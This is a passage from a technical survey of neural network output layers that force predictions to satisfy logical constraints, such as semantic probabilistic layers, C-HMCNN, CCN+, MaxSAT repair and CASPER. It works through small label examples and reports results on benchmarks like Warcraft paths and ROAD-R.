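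An easy way to ensure compatibility is to let q be a mixture of independent predictors. Each predictor is a product of separate label probabilities, which can be grouped in any way, so the mixture is compatible with every constraint circuit. Z is then the weighted average of the predictors' weighted model counts, and computing each count takes one pass through the constraint circuit.

### Putting the weights inside the constraint circuit

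Building and multiplying two circuits can be wasteful, so in the single-circuit version of the layer, the network attaches weights directly to the branches of the constraint circuit. For the photograph, it could give the "animal" branch a weight of 0.745 and the other branch 0.255. Within the "animal" branch, it could make "cat" true with probability 0.6 and "dog" with probability 0.3. These numbers reproduce the "After" column of the table. For example, "cat, animal" has a probability of 0.745 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.313.

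No division is necessary, because the weights at each sum add up to 1 and the circuit contains no route to a forbidden combination. The drawback is that the constraint determines the number of weights. This circuit has only three free numbers, while an arbitrary distribution over five combinations needs four.

### Correlations that the constraint does not impose

The missing number matters when a photograph clearly shows one animal that is equally likely to be a cat or a dog. The right answer is 50% for "cat, animal" and 50% for "dog, animal". Deleting forbidden combinations doesn't help, because the constraint allows a cat and a dog in the same picture. If "animal" is certain and the other two labels have independent probabilities of 0.5, the layer gives 25% to each of four combinations, including "cat, dog, animal" and "animal" alone.

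A mixture solves this by giving a weight of one half to each of two predictors, one that assigns probability 1 to "cat, animal" and another that assigns probability 1 to "dog, animal".

The single-circuit version can gain the same flexibility by averaging several copies of the whole circuit, each with its own weights, or by replacing individual sums inside the circuit with several versions of each. Forbidden combinations still have zero probability after either change.

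Ahmed and colleagues tried different numbers of copies and versions on validation data. They concluded that more were generally better, though the differences were mostly small and there were exceptions. On a collection of microalgae images, for example, the best setting with two copies got 54.68% of cases fully right, while the best with eight got 52.90%.

### Finding the most probable consistent output

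In a deterministic circuit, each combination follows only one path to the top. The computer can therefore find the most probable combination by replacing every sum with a maximum and keeping the best branch. If both circuits are deterministic as well as compatible, this gives the exact answer in time proportional to the product of their sizes.

A mixture is not deterministic, because several predictors can give probability to the same combination. Suppose that two predictors have equal weight and both are certain of "animal". One gives "cat" a probability of 0.6 and rules out "dog", and the other does the reverse. The totals are:

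- animal: 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4
- cat, animal: 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3
- dog, animal: 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3

"Animal" alone is the most probable. But if the computer takes the maximum over the predictors instead of the sum, "animal" scores 0.2, below the other two, which score 0.3. Ahmed and colleagues still use this shortcut for circuits that are not deterministic, because it takes time proportional to the size of the combined circuit.

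The shortcut can reduce accuracy by choosing the wrong route, but it cannot produce a forbidden output as long as q gives some allowed combination a positive probability. At least one route then has a value above zero, and every such route ends in a combination for which c is 1.

### The experiments of 2022

Ahmed and colleagues repeated the grid and sushi tasks from the semantic loss experiments and added the harder Warcraft task. In each task, all the methods used the same underlying network.

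| Task | Method | Exact match | Hamming score | Consistency rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid paths | independent layer | 5.6% | 85.9% | 7.0% |
| Grid paths | semantic loss | 28.5% | 83.1% | 75.2% |
| Grid paths | semantic loss with entropy | 30.1% | 83.0% | 91.6% |
| Grid paths | semantic probabilistic layer | 37.6% | 88.5% | 100% |
| Sushi rankings | independent layer | 1.0% | 75.8% | 2.7% |
| Sushi rankings | semantic loss | 15.0% | 72.4% | 69.8% |
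| Sushi rankings | semantic loss with entropy | 18.2% | 71.5% | 96.0% |
| Sushi rankings | semantic probabilistic layer | 20.8% | 72.4% | 100% |
| Warcraft paths | independent layer | 55.0% | 97.7% | 56.9% |
| Warcraft paths | semantic loss | 59.4% | 97.7% | 61.2% |
| Warcraft paths | semantic probabilistic layer | 78.2% | 96.3% | 100% |

Some of the semantic loss baselines are higher than in the 2018 results, mainly on the sushi rankings, but the new layer scores higher than both sets of baselines on exact match and consistency.

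The grid task had 1,600 examples, 320 of them for testing. The layer's lead of 7.5 percentage points over the entropy method amounts to 24 test grids, and Ahmed and colleagues give no error bars for it. The constraint also depended on the input, since a valid path could use only the edges present in that grid.

In the Warcraft task, a standard image network called ResNet-18 was given a 12×12 map and had to mark the route with the lowest total weight between opposite corners. The layer used a mixture of two, four or eight independent predictors. It scored 23.2 points higher than the plain network, a gap about half the size of the 43.1% of maps on which the plain network produced a broken path. When the layer missed the correct route, it still produced a valid one, usually with a similar total weight.

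To keep the circuit for the Warcraft constraint manageable, Ahmed and colleagues also allowed only paths shorter than 29 steps, a limit they guessed from the training maps. If the minimum-weight path on a new map had 29 or more steps, the layer could not output it.

The final experiment compared the new layer with the max-based layer on twelve datasets with hierarchical labels, each with between 56 and 499 classes. Eight were about gene function, two were medical images, one was the microalgae dataset and one was text. Averaged over ten runs, the new layer had a higher exact match on eleven datasets, and on the other the difference was not significant. The gain was 10.5 points on the microalgae, from 48.21% to 58.71%, and 6.3 points on one set of medical images. On the gene data, both layers got fewer than 8% of cases fully right.

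Both layers' predictions satisfied the constraints in every case, so the guarantee cannot explain the gains. The gains are better evidence that modelling correlations helps, although the two layers also train differently. The new layer's Hamming score was lower on eleven of the twelve collections, by at most 0.91 points.

The layer's main practical drawback was speed. Ahmed and colleagues had to compile the Warcraft constraint only once, which took 457 seconds. After that, each evaluation of the layer's loss took about 14 seconds, similar to the 16 seconds for semantic loss. But semantic loss adds no computation after training, while the layer took nearly 16 seconds for each evaluation when making predictions. For the hierarchies, compiling took at most 68 seconds and prediction took less than a second.

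### One branch for every alternative

MultiplexNet achieves the same consistency without a circuit. It needs the constraint in disjunctive normal form, a list of alternatives joined by "or", each a set of simple conditions joined by "and". The output layer has one branch per alternative, and each branch transforms the network's raw output so that it satisfies that alternative. The network learns which branch to use, and the output satisfies the constraint whichever branch it uses.

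Hoernle and colleagues illustrate this with a single number x that must be at least 2 or at most −2. If the raw output is r, the first branch returns 2 + g(r) and the second returns −2 − g(−r), where g is never negative. With g(r) = ln(1 + eʳ), which they used in their experiments, a raw output of 1 becomes 3.31 in the first branch and −2.31 in the second. The method thus covers linear inequalities between numbers, which the semantic probabilistic layer does not.

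They tested it on CIFAR-100, which has photographs of 100 kinds of object sorted into 20 groups such as trees. The constraint required the network to give nearly all its probability to any one group. This raised accuracy on the groups from 84.0% to 85.4% and the consistency rate from 83.8% to 100%, while accuracy on the 100 kinds fell from 75.0% to 74.4%. A network built by hand to choose the group first was also fully consistent, but its accuracy on the kinds was only 71.2%.

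The method's weakness is that its list of alternatives can grow exponentially, as Hoernle and colleagues acknowledge. The constraint on the photograph needs only two alternatives, "animal" and "neither cat nor dog", but twenty rules of the form "a or b", with no labels in common, have 2²⁰ alternatives, or about a million. A circuit can handle each rule separately and multiply the twenty results. For the Warcraft maps, Ahmed and colleagues put the number of valid paths at about ten billion, so a list of them would be too long to use.

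### Faster circuits

Circuits were slow partly because they are poorly suited to modern hardware. A graphics processor (GPU) is fast when it does the same operation on many numbers at once, but a compiled circuit is an irregular graph of small sums and products, and most software evaluated it one node at a time.

*KLay* (Maene, Derkinderen and Zuidberg Dos Martires, 2024) rearranges the circuit into layers and merges duplicate parts. Each node goes into a layer according to its height above the inputs, and extra nodes pass values upward so that every node needs only the results of the layer just below. A GPU can then compute a whole layer at once by looking up the values it needs and adding or multiplying them in groups.

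The Warcraft circuit has about 1.1 million nodes but only 84 layers. On the same GPU, the time for one training pass over 128 examples fell from 18.9 seconds to 1.59 milliseconds, which is about 12,000 times faster. The neural network took 2.80 milliseconds, so the circuit was no longer the bottleneck. For a circuit for hierarchical labels, the time fell from 176 milliseconds to about 1 millisecond.

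These times are for the constraint circuit alone. They are a good guide to the speed of a layer that uses a mixture of independent predictors, because it computes Z with one pass through that circuit per predictor. But Maene and colleagues note that circuits with many learned weights are usually much denser, and that their technique is of limited use for them.

*DeepLog* (2026), a general framework for neurosymbolic programs, uses KLay to evaluate its circuits. But speed still depends on the software and on how the constraint is encoded. Konathala and colleagues reported in 2026 that the semantic probabilistic layer timed out on 12×12 Warcraft maps, with a different encoding of the paths and a limit of five seconds per training example.

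Evaluating circuits faster does not make compiling them easier in principle. *DPNL* (2026) describes KLay and similar systems as improving execution rather than the inference procedure. *XLOG* (2026) moves compilation itself onto the GPU, but changing the hardware does not shrink an exponentially large circuit.

Approximate compilation can handle larger constraints, but it loses the guarantee. *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* replaces exact circuits with compressed ones, whose value for a combination is only close to 1 or 0. This made it possible to estimate the number of valid 9×9 Sudoku boards. However, some heavily compressed circuits estimated the total well but did not distinguish valid boards from invalid ones. Approximate circuits can still be useful for training, but if a layer used one in place of c, forbidden combinations could again get nonzero probability.

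## Layers for class hierarchies and logical rules

The semantic probabilistic layer predicts a whole combination of labels, so it needs a circuit for the constraint. A simpler kind of layer keeps one score per label and adjusts the scores directly. *Coherent Hierarchical Multi-Label Classification Networks* (Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz, 2020) introduced one for class hierarchies, where every constraint has the form "cat implies animal". The last layer of its network, C-HMCNN, is the max-based layer compared earlier with the semantic probabilistic layer.

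The layer gives each class the highest score among the class itself and all its subclasses. For the blurred photograph, "cat" stays at 0.6 and "dog" at 0.3, while "animal" rises from 0.45 to 0.6, the score of "cat". With a threshold of 0.5, the output is "cat, animal". The guarantee is hard because, for any scores the network could produce, the layer scores "animal" at least as high as "cat", so "animal" passes any threshold that "cat" passes.

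Many older systems enforced the hierarchy after training by lowering the subclass's score instead. "Cat" would then drop to 0.45, and a threshold of 0.5 would produce no labels. This output also satisfies the hierarchy, but it is wrong if the photograph shows a cat.

### A loss to match the layer

Training a network through this layer with the ordinary loss can teach it the wrong thing. Suppose a photograph shows a horse, and the network gives "cat" 0.3 and "animal" 0.1. The layer raises "animal" to 0.3, using the score for "cat". Cross-entropy compares these outputs with the correct labels, "animal" and "not cat":

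loss = −ln(1 − 0.3) − ln(0.3)

Both terms now depend on the "cat" score. The first term pushes it down, but the second pushes it up more strongly. The slope for "cat" is 1/0.7 − 1/0.3, or about −1.9, so training raises the "cat" score on a picture of a horse. The slope for the network's own "animal" score is zero because the layer did not use that score.

C-HMCNN therefore uses its own loss. When a class is correct, the loss takes the maximum only over the class's subclasses that are also correct. "Cat" is wrong here, so the second term becomes −ln(0.1). The slopes are then about +1.4 for "cat" and −10 for "animal", so training correctly lowers the "cat" score and raises the "animal" score.

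The problem gets worse in deeper hierarchies, because every correct superclass adds another term that raises the wrong subclass's score. Ordinary cross-entropy lowers that score only if it is above 0.5 when there is one such superclass, or above 0.91 when there are ten. In 2021, Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz proved that their loss never pushes any score in the wrong direction.

The loss also lets the network rely on the layer for some predictions, which Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz call delegation. If the blurred photograph does show a cat, the "cat" score already brings the "animal" output to 0.6, so the loss doesn't push the network to raise its own "animal" score.

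### When delegation pays

A small experiment on points in a square shows why delegating part of a class's prediction to its subclass can be useful. Class A was everything inside a small rectangle, and class B was everything inside either that rectangle or a larger one, so A was a subclass of B. If the small rectangle lies inside the large one, B is a single rectangle, which is easy to learn directly. But if the two are apart, B has two separate pieces, and it is easier to learn A and the rest of B separately and then combine them.

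Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz built a network with only four hidden units for each approach and compared the two with C-HMCNN. Each of the two did well in the arrangement that suited it and worse in the other. C-HMCNN did well in both, and at all nine positions as the small rectangle moved from outside the large one to its centre. It delegated the prediction for B to A for every point in A when the rectangles were apart, for 85% of the points at a halfway position, and for none when one rectangle was inside the other.

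A second experiment, with nine overlapping rectangles, compared the matching loss with ordinary cross-entropy. The measure was the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision (the share of assigned labels that are right) and recall (the share of right labels that the model assigns) over all thresholds. The best possible score is 1. Over ten runs, the layer averaged 0.938 with cross-entropy and 0.974 with the matching loss. Cross-entropy made training less reliable. Its worst run scored 0.871, compared with 0.964 for the matching loss, though the best run scored 0.990 with either loss.

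It is less clear how much each part contributes on real data. Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz tested this on eight gene-function datasets in 2020 and again in 2021. The averages over the eight are:

| Version | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, scores corrected afterwards | 0.225 | 0.244 |
| Trained through the layer, ordinary loss | 0.237 | 0.242 |
| Trained through the layer, matching loss | 0.241 | 0.264 |

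In the 2020 results, most of the gain came from training through the layer. In the 2021 results, training through the layer gave no improvement by itself, and the whole gain came from the loss. The two columns are not directly comparable because the 2020 scores are for validation data and the corrections in the first row differ. The 2020 correction lowered subclass scores, while the 2021 correction used the max-based layer. In both years, the full method was the best of the three on every dataset.

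The main comparison tested C-HMCNN on 20 datasets, the largest with more than 4,000 classes: 16 on gene function, two of medical images, one of microalgae and one of text. C-HMCNN scored highest on 17 of the 20. On the gene data it never led by more than 0.015, and on one gene dataset it trailed by 0.051. On the microalgae, however, it scored 0.758, while the next best method scored 0.530. The strongest competing method had no public code, so the comparison used the scores reported in its paper.

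### Rules with "not"

A hierarchy can represent the fact that a stomach is part of the digestive system, but not a rule such as "if a scan shows the abdomen, but neither the middle nor the upper abdomen, then it shows the lower abdomen". Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz extended their layer to rules like this in 2021, in a model called the coherent-by-construction network (CCN). Each rule has a list of conditions, some of which may be negated, and a single label as its conclusion.

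The layer scores a rule by its weakest condition, counting "not X" as one minus the score of X. It then raises the conclusion to at least that score. Suppose the network gives these scores to a scan:

- abdomen: 0.8
- middle abdomen: 0.3
- upper abdomen: 0.1
- lower abdomen: 0.4

The conditions score 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, so the rule scores 0.7 and "lower abdomen" rises from 0.4 to 0.7. With a threshold of 0.5, the output is "abdomen, lower abdomen". If "middle abdomen" had scored 0.6, its negation would score 0.4, so the rule would have no effect and the output would be "abdomen, middle abdomen".

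Negation also creates a new kind of error, in which a missed label can cause a false one. If the scan shows the middle abdomen but the network gives that label only 0.45, the rule scores 0.55 and the layer wrongly adds "lower abdomen".

### Why the rules need an order

A rule that relies on "not X" is safe only if no later rule can add X. Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz therefore require the rules to be stratified, a condition from logic programming. Stratified rules can be sorted into levels so that every rule that could add X is in an earlier level than any rule that uses "not X".

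To test whether a set of rules is stratified, one can draw an arrow from each condition to its conclusion and mark the arrow if the condition is negated. The rules are stratified if no loop contains a marked arrow. A class hierarchy is always stratified because its rules have no negated conditions.

Loops without negation are harmless. Take the labels "cat", "other animal" and "animal", with these rules:

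- cat implies animal
- other animal implies animal
- animal and not cat implies other animal

"Animal" and "other animal" depend on each other, but the rules negate only "cat", and no rule can add "cat", so the layer fixes the score for "cat" first and then handles the other two. With scores of 0.2 for "cat", 0.3 for "other animal" and 0.6 for "animal", it raises "other animal" to 0.6.

If this photograph shows a cat, ordinary cross-entropy again makes the wrong correction. The false "other animal" got its score from "animal", so training would lower "animal", even though the picture shows one. The matching loss for CCN instead corrects the low score for "cat", raising it strongly, with a slope of −10, and raises "animal" too.

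For stratified rules, Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz prove that the final set of labels is the only one with four properties: it contains every label the network predicted, it satisfies all the rules, every added label is the conclusion of a rule whose conditions hold, and no smaller set containing the network's labels satisfies the rules. Within a level, adding a label can trigger more rules but cannot cancel the reason for an earlier addition, so the order of additions does not matter. Finding the set takes time proportional to the number of rules.

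The rules "not cat implies dog" and "not dog implies cat" form a loop through negation, so they are not stratified. If the network predicts neither animal, adding either one would satisfy both rules, and the rules don't determine which to add. Applying both rules to the original scores would add both animals, although one is enough. With many such rules, finding a smallest set of labels to add can take exponential time.

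An engineer could fix this by deleting one of the two rules, since each alone means "cat or dog". But the choice of which rule to keep affects the output. If "cat" scores 0.45 and "dog" 0.1, the first rule raises "dog" to 0.55 and the output is "dog", even though the network gave "cat" a much higher score. The second rule raises "cat" to 0.9 and the output is "cat". Semantic loss avoids this problem because it depends only on which combinations are allowed, however the engineer writes the rule.

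### What a layer that only adds labels cannot do

CCN adds labels but never removes them. This always allows a consistent output, because each rule ends in a label that the layer may add, so in the worst case adding every label would satisfy all the rules. The drawback is that false labels stay and may cause the layer to add others. If the network wrongly predicts "cat" for a picture of an empty cushion, the layer also adds "animal", which is wrong too.

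The layer also cannot enforce "not red light, or not green light". If the network predicts both, no addition will help.

Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz tested CCN on 16 public datasets of text, images, music and genes. The datasets had no logical rules, so they used Apriori, an algorithm that finds items that regularly occur together, to extract between 1 and 344 rules per dataset. The experiments therefore tested CCN on regularities found in data and provide less evidence about how it performs with rules that experts write.

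The experiments compared CCN with four other methods and used the same layer to correct each method's outputs so that all satisfied the constraints. CCN had the best average rank on all six accuracy measures, and its lead over the runner-up was statistically significant on five. CCN was slightly better than the same network with the layer added only after training, with a Hamming score at most 0.4 percentage points higher on any dataset.

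### Adding and removing labels in a chosen order

CCN+ (2024), the successor to CCN, can handle rules that require removing a label. *PiShield* (Stoian, Tatomir and colleagues, 2024) presents software that includes CCN+ and accepts any propositional formula written as a list of clauses. A clause joins labels or negated labels with "or", as in "not cat, or animal".

A layer of this kind can deal with the labels one at a time, in a chosen order. When it reaches a label, it raises or lowers the score as far as the rules require, given the labels already fixed, and does not revisit those earlier labels. The order can change the output, as the blurred photograph shows:

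| Order | Cat | Dog | Animal | Output at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat, dog, animal | 0.6 | 0.3 | raised to 0.6 | cat, animal |
| animal, cat, dog | lowered to 0.45 | 0.3 | 0.45 | no labels |

The first order gives the same result as C-HMCNN, and the second gives the same result as the older method of lowering subclass scores. Both results satisfy the constraint. It makes sense to start with the labels that the network predicts most reliably, because later labels are adjusted to fit them.

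A layer that sets labels one at a time can reach a label for which no value satisfies the rules. Suppose the rules are "cat implies animal" and "plant implies not animal", where "plant" means that the whole picture shows a plant, and the layer sets the labels in the order cat, plant, animal. If it sets both "cat" and "plant" to true, the rules require "animal" to be both true and false.

Suppose the rules are "not cat, or animal" and "not animal, or not plant". If the layer predicted both "cat" and "plant", "animal" would have to be both true and false. To prevent this, a compile phase runs once before training and derives a new rule from the two, "not cat, or not plant". An apply phase then runs on every input and uses the new rule when it reaches "plant". If "cat" has passed the threshold, the layer keeps "plant" below it, so "animal" can be true. However, combining rules can produce a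 very large number of new ones.

### The driving rules

The driving dataset ROAD-R shows why removing labels matters. Of its 243 rules, 214 forbid a pair of labels, such as "car" and "cyclist". Every label in these rules is negated, so CCN cannot enforce them. Another 27 rules link road users to actions, such as "only pedestrians and cyclists can wait to cross". The last two require every box to contain at least one road user or traffic light, and everything except traffic lights to have a location.

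Giunchiglia and colleagues wrote an initial set of rules by hand, removed any rule that followed from the others, and kept only those that every human label in the dataset satisfied. They left out rules that people break in real life, such as "pedestrians should cross at crossings".

A rule can agree with the labels and still be false. One of the 243 rules is "a cyclist cannot brake". It fits the data, where the "brake" label refers to a vehicle slowing down with its brake lights lit, but real cyclists do brake. A layer that enforces this rule could never predict that a cyclist is braking.

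Giunchiglia and colleagues tested six detectors that shared the same basic design but processed the sequence of video frames differently. The share of the detectors' predictions that broke a rule was always above 90% and reached 99% at a score threshold of 0.9. Most predictions broke about two rules. The most accurate detector broke rules more often than the least accurate one.

Giunchiglia and colleagues then added the rules in two ways. They applied a fuzzy-logic penalty during training, in three versions. After training, they used a solver to correct the prediction to a nearby combination of labels that the rules allow. One type of correction changed as few labels as possible. Another gave each label a weight, based on how reliably the detector predicts that label and how confident it was in that particular prediction, and minimised the total weight of the changed labels.

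The table gives the average accuracy of the six detectors with the penalty that scored best. Accuracy here is mean average precision, on a scale from 0 to 100. A predicted box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half the area the two boxes cover together.

| Method | Accuracy | Always consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Original detectors | 29.57 | no |
| Correction with the fewest changes | 29.30 | yes |
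| Correction weighted by reliability | 29.64 | yes |
| Training penalty | 30.25 | no |
| Training penalty and weighted correction | 30.35 | yes |

Changing the fewest labels reduced the accuracy of every detector. If a box has both "red light" and "green light", removing either one counts as a single change, so this method does not favor keeping the more credible label. Weighting the changes avoided the loss of accuracy but barely improved on the original predictions. These figures use the best setting for each method, so a difference of 0.07 points means little.

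On this task, the penalty produced nearly all of the gain in average accuracy. It did not significantly reduce the number of predictions that broke a rule, so all the consistency came from the correction.

The benefit of the penalty also depends on how much labelled data there is. Stoian, Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz (2023), in *Exploiting T-norms for Deep Learning in Autonomous Driving*, trained one of the detectors on different shares of the ROAD-R labels. With 20% of the labels, the best penalty raised accuracy from 26.81 to 30.76. With all of them, the same penalty lowered it from 33.39 to 32.16, although another version raised it to 34.42. With 10% of the labels, applying a penalty to unlabelled video as well improved on ordinary training by up to 2.75 points.

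They also had to reduce memory use. The detector considers tens of thousands of candidate boxes per frame, and the standard way of computing the penalty stores a number for every combination of box, rule and label. They estimated that this would need more than 100 gigabytes. Since most rules mention only two labels, they updated each rule's score one label at a time, which cut memory use to below 25 gigabytes.

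### Software and current uses

PiShield provides these layers for PyTorch, a widely used neural network library. The user supplies the number of outputs and a text file with one rule per line. The layer can be put into the network before training or applied only to finished predictions. Rules can also be linear inequalities, such as requiring a patient's highest recorded haemoglobin level to be at least as high as the lowest.

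Stoian and colleagues report gains from training with the layer in three applications:

| Application | Baseline | With the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Gene function | 0.225 | 0.241 |
| Driving scenes (ROAD-R) | 0.288 | 0.303 |
| Artificial data tables | 0.430 | 0.458 |

Each row uses a different accuracy measure. The driving result is for CCN+, which gained 1.5 points on the 0-to-100 scale. Weighted correction after training gained only 0.07 points, though in a separate experiment. Stoian and colleagues describe the baselines as unconstrained, but the gene-function figures are the 2020 averages given above, and Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz had already made that baseline consistent by correcting its scores after training.

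The guarantee covers only the rules in the file, and it is easy to make small mistakes when writing them. An example in the PiShield paper is meant to require that a traffic light always has exactly one colour. All four of its rules begin with "not traffic light, or", so they apply only when the network predicts a traffic light. If it predicts "red" and "green" but no traffic light, the output satisfies every rule. A separate rule, "not red, or not green", would exclude this output.

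The 2020 C-HMCNN layer for hierarchies is still in use. In *GHiML*, a study of seafloor photographs, Xu, Ayyagari and colleagues (2026) call it the predominant framework for this kind of constrained classification. A photograph can show several organisms, each with its own place in a hierarchy, and the largest seafloor hierarchy in the study has 293 classes. Every model in the main comparison ends in the C-HMCNN layer, so the study does not test it against alternatives.

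The proof for C-HMCNN assumes one threshold for all classes, but rare classes often need their own, and separate thresholds can break the guarantee. If "cat" and "animal" both score 0.6, and the thresholds are 0.5 for "cat" and 0.7 for "animal", the output is "cat" without "animal". Xu, Ayyagari and colleagues prevent this by keeping each class's threshold no higher than those of its subclasses.

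A simpler method replaced the C-HMCNN loss for a separate collection of plants, animals and fungi, in which each photograph has exactly one species label. The network divides a total probability of 1 among 10,000 species, and each larger group's probability is the sum of its species' probabilities, so a group can never score lower than one of its members. This would not work for the seafloor photographs, because two organisms in the same picture may both need a probability close to 1.

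## Layers that project or repair a prediction

CCN+ adjusts one label's score at a time. Another way to guarantee consistency is to check the whole output, keep it if it satisfies the constraint, and otherwise replace it with the nearest combination of labels that does. Buleshnyi, Zombori and Benedikt (2026) call this a repair operator in *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity*. For yes-or-no labels, they measure nearness by the number of labels that change.

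For the blurred photograph, this definition allows more than one answer. The network outputs only "cat", and either adding "animal" or removing "cat", which leaves no labels, would repair the output in one change. In a three-label example from Buleshnyi and colleagues, changing any one of the labels repairs the forbidden output.

Breaking such ties sensibly requires a penalty for each change. One natural penalty is the log-odds of the network's original decision, which is the logarithm of that decision's probability divided by the probability of the opposite decision. The network gives "animal" a probability of 0.45, so the penalty for adding it is ln(0.55/0.45).

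| Repaired output | Changes | Cost | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat, animal | add "animal" | 0.20 | 0.189 |
| no labels | remove "cat" | 0.41 | 0.154 |
| animal | remove "cat", add "animal" | 0.61 | 0.126 |

The repair with the lowest penalty is "cat, animal", which is also the most probable consistent output. The two always match when the output layer treats labels as independent. Adding "animal" multiplies the combination's probability by 0.45/0.55, and the penalty is the negative logarithm of that factor.

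The choice of penalty for changing a label can affect which labels the repair changes. In the driving experiments, Giunchiglia and colleagues multiplied the detector's reliability on a label by its confidence in that decision. If the detector is equally reliable on all labels, changing one label with a confidence of 0.99 has a smaller penalty than changing two with a confidence of 0.51 each, because 0.99 is less than 1.02. With log-odds, the penalty is 4.6 for the confident label and 0.08 for the two undecided ones together, so the repair would change the undecided ones.

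### Finding the cheapest repair

With three labels, a program can compare every allowed combination, but the driving data has nearly five million allowed combinations. Giunchiglia and colleagues point out that even deciding whether a given number of changes is enough to reach an allowed output is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case.

They therefore used a MaxSAT solver, a program for problems that mix strict requirements with preferences. The constraint becomes a set of hard clauses, which must hold. Each of the network's decisions becomes a soft clause, weighted by the penalty for changing it. The solver finds the combination of decisions that satisfies every hard clause and minimizes the total weight of the soft clauses violated.

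For the photograph, the hard clauses are "not cat, or animal" and "not dog, or animal". The soft clauses are "cat" (0.41), "not dog" (0.85) and "not animal" (0.20). MaxHS, the solver in the driving experiments, belongs to a family that works roughly as follows:

1. Test whether all the clauses can hold together. They cannot, because "cat" and "not animal" conflict under the first hard clause.
2. Find the cheapest set of soft clauses whose removal would resolve every conflict found so far. Here that is "not animal".
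3. Test the remaining clauses. "Cat" and "not dog" can both hold if "animal" is true, so the answer is "cat, animal".

If the last test had found another conflict, the solver would have returned to step 2 with both conflicts. It stops only when the lowest-penalty way to resolve the known conflicts also satisfies the whole constraint, so no repair can have a lower penalty.

Despite the theoretical worst case, each repair took at most about a millisecond on the driving data. The repair set the score of each changed label to 0.001 above or below the threshold. Added labels therefore usually ranked below those the detector had predicted, and this ranking affects average precision.

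A solver can also prevent a forbidden output instead of repairing it. *Constraint-aware Learning of Probabilistic Sequential Models for Multi-Label Classification* (2025) describes a model that predicts labels one after another and keeps several promising partial label combinations at each step. A SAT solver, which tests whether a formula can be true, checks that each partial combination can still be completed without breaking the constraint. This works for any propositional constraint but requires solver calls throughout every prediction.

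### Projecting a single choice

A repaired output jumps from one combination to another, so it has no useful slope for gradient descent. Konathala and colleagues' CASPER layer replaces the jump with a projection, which moves the network's list of probabilities to the closest point in an allowed region.

CASPER works with categorical variables, each of which takes one value from a list. A yes-or-no label is a variable with two values. Suppose a variable for the kind of animal has these probabilities:

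- cat: 0.6
- dog: 0.25
- horse: 0.15

If the constraint rules out "cat", the projection has to make "dog" or "horse" the most probable value while changing the probabilities as little as possible. Konathala and colleagues measure the change as the sum of the squared changes in the individual probabilities. The smallest change that favors "dog" lowers "cat" and raises "dog" until both reach 0.425, for a total of 0.061. Favoring "horse" would require a total of 0.101, so the layer selects "dog". A tiny margin, ε, breaks the tie between "dog" and "cat".

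The calculation is harder if only "horse" is allowed. "Cat" and "horse" meet at 0.375, which is above "dog" at 0.25, so "dog" can stay there. In general, the meeting point and the set of values that have to move depend on each other, and solving for them exactly requires sorting the probabilities.

CASPER uses a shortcut that needs no sorting. For a candidate value t with probability p(t), let A be the set of other values whose probability is at least p(t) − ε. The layer then sets:

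new p(t) = (p(t) + sum of the probabilities in A + |A| × ε) / (1 + |A|)

Here |A| is the number of values in A. The probability of each value in A becomes the new p(t) minus ε, and all other probabilities stay the same. For "horse", A contains both "cat" and "dog", so all three end up at about 0.333. This changes the probability of "dog" unnecessarily, but "horse" still has the highest probability by the margin ε.

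Konathala and colleagues prove that the shortcut and the exact projection always select the same value, the allowed one with the highest original probability. A program could therefore pick the final answer directly, without computing the projection. The projection matters only for training, or for a later component that uses the probabilities.

During training, the layer averages the probabilities of "cat", "dog" and "horse", so the loss sends the same gradient back to all three and cannot push them apart. Konathala and colleagues add a penalty proportional to the squared distance between the probabilities before and after the projection. In this example, the penalty lowers "cat" and raises "horse" in the network's own output. It pulls the network's output towards the layer's output whether or not that is correct, so the ordinary loss is still needed to push the network towards the correct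 answer.

### From one choice to many

CASPER processes multiple variables in an order the user chooses. At each step, it computes which values are still possible given the earlier results, then projects the variable onto those values. As with CCN+, the order can change the answer. For the blurred photograph, starting with "cat" gives the labels "cat" and "animal", while starting with "animal" gives no labels.

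The second order would produce no labels even if the network gave "cat" 0.99 and "animal" 0.49. A repair weighted by log-odds would add "animal" (weight 0.04) rather than remove "cat" (weight 4.6). So although each step of CASPER is a projection, the whole sequence may not reach the nearest allowed combination. Konathala and colleagues prove that the result is the same as greedily taking the most probable permitted value at each step.

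Like CCN+, CASPER compiles the constraint in advance so that no early decision leaves a later variable without a permitted value. It uses signed resolution, a version of CCN+'s clause-combining step that handles variables with more than two values, whereas CCN+ needs a separate yes-or-no label for every value.

Suppose the kind of animal comes last, after "indoors" and "saddle", and there are two rules:

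- If the photograph is indoors, the animal is a cat or a dog.
- If there is a saddle, the animal is a horse.

The sets {cat, dog} and {horse} have no value in common, so the two conditions cannot both hold. Signed resolution derives the rule "not indoors, or not saddle". When the layer later reaches "saddle", it uses this rule to exclude that label from an indoor photograph. With three or more values, a conflict may also need three rules at once. For example, the sets {cat, dog}, {dog, horse} and {cat, horse} overlap in pairs, but no value belongs to all three.

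Compilation works backwards from the last variable, adding a rule about the earlier variables for each such conflict. Any earlier values that satisfy the compiled rules then leave at least one allowed value for the next variable. Konathala and colleagues use this to prove that the output satisfies the constraint for every input, network and order of variables, as long as the constraint is satisfiable and ε is small enough.

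### What compiling costs

The computation required depends on how closely the rules connect the variables. Conflict width measures this using a graph with a line between any two variables that share a rule. The procedure goes through the variables from last to first and, at each one, connects all its earlier neighbours to one another. The conflict width is the largest number of earlier neighbours that any variable ends up with.

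With r rules, n variables, at most k values per variable and a conflict width of w, compilation takes time proportional to at most (r + n) × k^(w+1). Compilation is fast when the width is small, but the bound grows exponentially with the width. No compilation method can avoid exponential growth in every case unless P = NP, because compiling a constraint also determines whether it is satisfiable.

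The order of variables affects the width as well as the answer. In the photograph example, putting "animal" last gives a width of 2, because both "cat" and "dog" come before it, while putting it first gives a width of 1. So the order with the better bound produces the worse output if the photograph shows a cat.

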